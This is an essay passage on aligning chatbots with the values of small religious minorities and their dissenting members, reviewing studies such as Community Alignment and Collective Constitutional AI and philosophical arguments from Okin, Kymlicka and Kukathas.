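Even identifying the worst-off group is difficult. Comparisons between two answers show only the difference in their rewards. Adding five points to every reward for one group would leave the predicted choices unchanged but could change which group appears worst off. A developer therefore can't determine from the training data alone which group is least satisfied.

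The outcome also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Under policy B the religious minority scores 0.6, but this could be an average of 0.8 for the 70 percent who agree with its leaders and about 0.13 for the 30 percent who don't. If the developer counts them as one group, the rule uses only the average, not the dissenters' much lower score. Chakraborty and colleagues group annotators by their choices rather than by religion or ethnicity, which helps, but they fixed the number of groups at two in their experiments, so a small group of dissenters would have ended up inside one of those two.

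### Offering answers that a minority might choose

People can't express a preference for an answer that nobody shows them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies to compare, a religious annotator has to pick one of them, and the developer can't learn whether the annotator would have preferred a religious reply.

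The researchers, most of them at Meta, first measured how common this problem is. They asked nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday requests. Some replies leaned toward traditional or secular values, others toward security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country. But 21 models answering in English nearly always leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four replies to a request, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional reply.

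When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose sharply, to 60 percent. They then fine-tuned models to favor each kind of value. Models tuned on ordinary replies did little better than chance against the originals, but those tuned on the more varied replies won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o chose the preferred replies in these experiments, so they show that a model can learn such preferences but don't show that it learned those of real people.

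Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

The dataset could only partly protect a small religious minority, because its balanced subsets match each country on age, gender and ethnicity but not on religion. When a model generates four replies that are meant to be diverse, it can also include only the values it comes up with. It will probably give a generally religious answer to the woman's question before one that reflects her own community's values.

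#### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can also lose a minority's view after collecting it if they keep only the annotators' majority rating. C-3PO's vote among languages has the same weakness. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested keeping every rating instead. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged replies on gender-related subjects and disagreed in about 85 percent of cases. Across seven models, training on every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53 percent more than training on the majority rating did.

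Keeping every rating also provided about three times as many ratings for training, which may explain part of the improvement. Less toxic replies are also not necessarily fairer to minorities. The study is more useful as a warning against treating groups as uniform. Raters of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed with one another about toxicity at only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Training a model on "Black preferences" or "conservative preferences" would therefore still require choosing between people who disagree.

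### Letting the public write the rules

A developer can ask the public for general principles instead of collecting opinions on thousands of replies. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, then trained a model on the most widely accepted rules.

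They used a measure called group-aware consensus to keep the larger side from outvoting the smaller. Software sorted the participants into opinion groups according to their votes, and each statement $s$ received the score

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Suppose 95 percent of a large group but only 20 percent of a small one agree with a rule. Its score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A rule that 86 percent of both groups accept scores 0.74. If the large group makes up 90 percent of voters, the first rule would win a simple vote by 87.5 to 86 percent, but the second wins on consensus. The effective cutoff was 0.723.

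The resulting model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two models performed equally well in language and mathematics. One of the public's rules was that the model should be adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities. A minority can therefore gain from such a process when most other people sympathize with it.

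*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a rule needed support from at least 72.3 percent of *each* group. But this only lets a minority block rules, not add them. If 95 percent of a small group want a rule and 40 percent of the large group agree, while the rest are unsure, the score is 0.38 and the rule fails. A religious community that wanted the chatbot to respect its dietary laws could lose because most people had no opinion.

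The veto is also limited to groups that the software finds, and here it found two. A faith with 1 percent of the population would have had about ten participants, too few to form a group. The sample matched the country on age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers couldn't track race with the survey company's tools. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and not globally representative, so the rules it produced have no special authority in India or Nigeria.

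A company can also ignore the results. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) point out that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles for its later models. They describe most such projects as consultation, in which people give their opinions but the company decides.

### Proposals with little or no testing

#### Models that communities run

Peter and Devlin would give communities control over how a model behaves in a particular use, such as a chatbot that advises voters. Models with downloadable weights make this partly possible, since a group can adjust one without the developer's permission. Researchers have tested technical approaches. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several smaller ones, each adapted to a community, and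 another model merges their answers. The 2026 paper instead trains one small model to present several perspectives on its own.

These experiments don't test the transfer of power that Peter and Devlin want. To adapt a model, a community would need money, technical skill and enough text, and the smallest communities are short of all three. The community would also have to decide who speaks for it. If a council of elders chooses the training examples, the model may describe the tradition very accurately and still leave out the views of everyone who disagrees with the council.

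#### Studying what a custom means

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, think more data of the usual kind won't be enough. They borrow from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who observed that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but have different meanings. A survey can record that a community expects its members to marry within the faith. But the woman has more need to know whether a family that objects will cut off a daughter forever or come around when the first grandchild is born, and learning that takes interviews and long observation.

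Orlowski and colleagues want models to produce "thick outputs" that reflect such meanings. They say this requires a model to represent a clearly limited cultural context, be capable of nuance, and tie its answer to the context and intent in the user's prompt. They also want researchers to evaluate models with ethnography and user feedback, because a 90 percent score on questions about a culture doesn't show that a model understands it.

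Orlowski and colleagues argue persuasively about what surveys miss, but they built no model and ran no test. Interviews are slow and expensive, and an outsider who studies a community often begins with the people who speak for it. The third condition also carries a risk because it includes context that a prompt only implies. A model that fills in that context may go back to inferring a person's beliefs from their language.

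#### Reporting results for each group

A developer who reports only policy A's overall score of 0.82 hides its score of 0.1 for the minority. Publishing both scores would reveal the problem, though it would not improve any answers. Such reporting is rare. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 tests of cultural alignment and classified 97.1 percent as focused on the majority.

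Small sample sizes limit what such reports can show. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has about ten members. If half of them approve of a model's answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 31 percentage points. Researchers would have to recruit extra people from small groups, and would still miss divisions within those groups.

#### Letting users describe themselves

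A user can avoid much of this by explaining their own situation. In *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlík and Barez (2025) used a case study of GPT-4o to argue that a model's fit with a culture depends on how people structure their interactions with it. The woman could write that she is religious, loves her parents and isn't sure she agrees with them about marriage, a combination that no survey category contains. This approach works for a community of any size, and the model doesn't have to draw boundaries between groups.

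Developers can make it easier for people to tell a model about their tradition by having the model ask, or by letting people save a description that they can edit. But models don't always use this information well, and mentioning a religion may lead to stereotyped answers. Some users also have good reason not to mention their faith, such as members of a persecuted religion who would be telling a company about it, or teenagers who share a phone with their parents. A model therefore has to give decent answers to people who reveal nothing.

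### Minorities within minorities

All these remedies treat the minority as the party that needs protection, but minorities have dissenters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on multiculturalism lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children among the vulnerable members of minority groups. It also notes that leaders may exaggerate how united a group is to strengthen its claims on the wider society. A developer who consults only the leaders will probably come away thinking the group is more united than it is.

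The philosopher Susan Moller Okin described a case from India in a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* A successful lawyer divorced his wife after 40 years of marriage and left her without an income at 73. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims were outraged that judges from the Hindu majority had interpreted Muslim law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that overturned the decision. The act protected the minority from the majority's courts at the expense of divorced Muslim women. (Indian courts have since restored much of the lost protection.)

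Okin doesn't deny that minorities often need special rights. At a minimum, she demands that anyone who claims rights for a group make sure its women are consulted, and not only the elders or the men. For a developer, this means recruiting annotators and advisers from throughout a community and interviewing some of them in private.

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, supports a group's claim to "external protections" from the power of the larger society but rejects its claim to impose "internal restrictions" on what its own members may do. By this standard, a chatbot should describe a small faith accurately and without contempt, but should not hide from the faith's members that they may leave.

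The distinction is harder to apply when one measure both protects a group from outsiders and restricts its own members. Feminist critics give the example of self-government for Native communities, which may let leaders adopt membership rules that discriminate against women. A chatbot controlled by a religious community similarly protects the community from a foreign company's values but also lets whoever controls it decide what members read.

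Chandran Kukathas argues instead that there are no group rights, only the freedom of individuals to form associations and leave them, and that the state should be indifferent to what happens inside. His condition, as Parekh summarizes it in *Varied Moral World*, is that a community must allow its dissenting members to leave. On this view nobody has to reform the community, and a chatbot should not try. But Kukathas accepts that some communities would enforce arranged marriages and leave children unable to read. A woman who has never been to school and owns nothing is formally free to leave such a community but unable to do so in practice.

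Okin adds that the terms of leaving also affect people who stay. She draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that how easily someone can leave affects how much influence they have. If a husband can divorce easily and his wife can't, he has more power when they disagree. A chatbot can shift that balance a little, for instance by telling a wife what support she could claim, but it can't give her a home or an income.

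Some members who follow a strict rule don't need rescuing. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, a reply to Okin, Bhabha criticizes liberals for picturing minorities as passive subjects of their cultures, as patriarchal elders do. In *Culture Constrains*, Halley objects that people too often discuss these conflicts as if they concerned only women. A gay son in a devout family is in a similar position. If his parent asks a steerable chatbot for advice from the congregation's point of view, the advice respects the parent's tradition, but the son has to live with it and didn't choose that point of view.

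### What to tell a member who questions the tradition

The woman who wants to marry outside her faith may eventually ask a chatbot whether the rule against it is wrong. Reciting the official teaching would favor her leaders' view, while telling her to follow her heart would favor that of the other 90 percent of the country.

It can do better by explaining what the tradition teaches and why, and which of its members disagree. It should tell her what the law allows and what she might lose by marrying him, such as contact with her parents or a place in the congregation. It should also ask what she wants. She may be looking for a way out, or for an argument from her own scriptures that would let her marry him and stay.

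Kukathas, Kymlicka and Okin all provide reasons to give her this information. She can't use a right to leave if she doesn't know about it, withholding it would restrict her on the group's behalf, and her voice should count as much as an elder's. They would probably disagree about whether the chatbot should also call the rule unjust. If the community lets its sons marry outsiders but not its daughters, Okin's argument supports saying that the rule treats women unequally and ought to change. Kukathas would leave that judgment to the members. The chatbot can state the inequality as a fact, report that some members object to it, and let her draw her own conclusion. If her family threatens her, the chatbot should condemn the threats and help her find protection under any of these views, because even a minimal morality condemns coercion.

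The same approach is fair to a community's leaders. An AI should help an elder write a good sermon in favor of marrying within the faith, but not a letter meant to frighten a particular woman into obedience. A letter warning her that the congregation will shun her falls somewhere between the two. Kukathas's freedom of association includes the freedom to stop associating with someone, but in Okin's view, women stay quiet partly because they are threatened with losing everyone they know.

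These answers matter most in chatbots that a community runs for its own members, because OpenAI lets outside developers set a chatbot's viewpoint without telling users. A community should be free to offer a chatbot that teaches its faith. But members should know who controls it and whether anyone can read their conversations, and the chatbot should never hide what the law says or how to get outside help.
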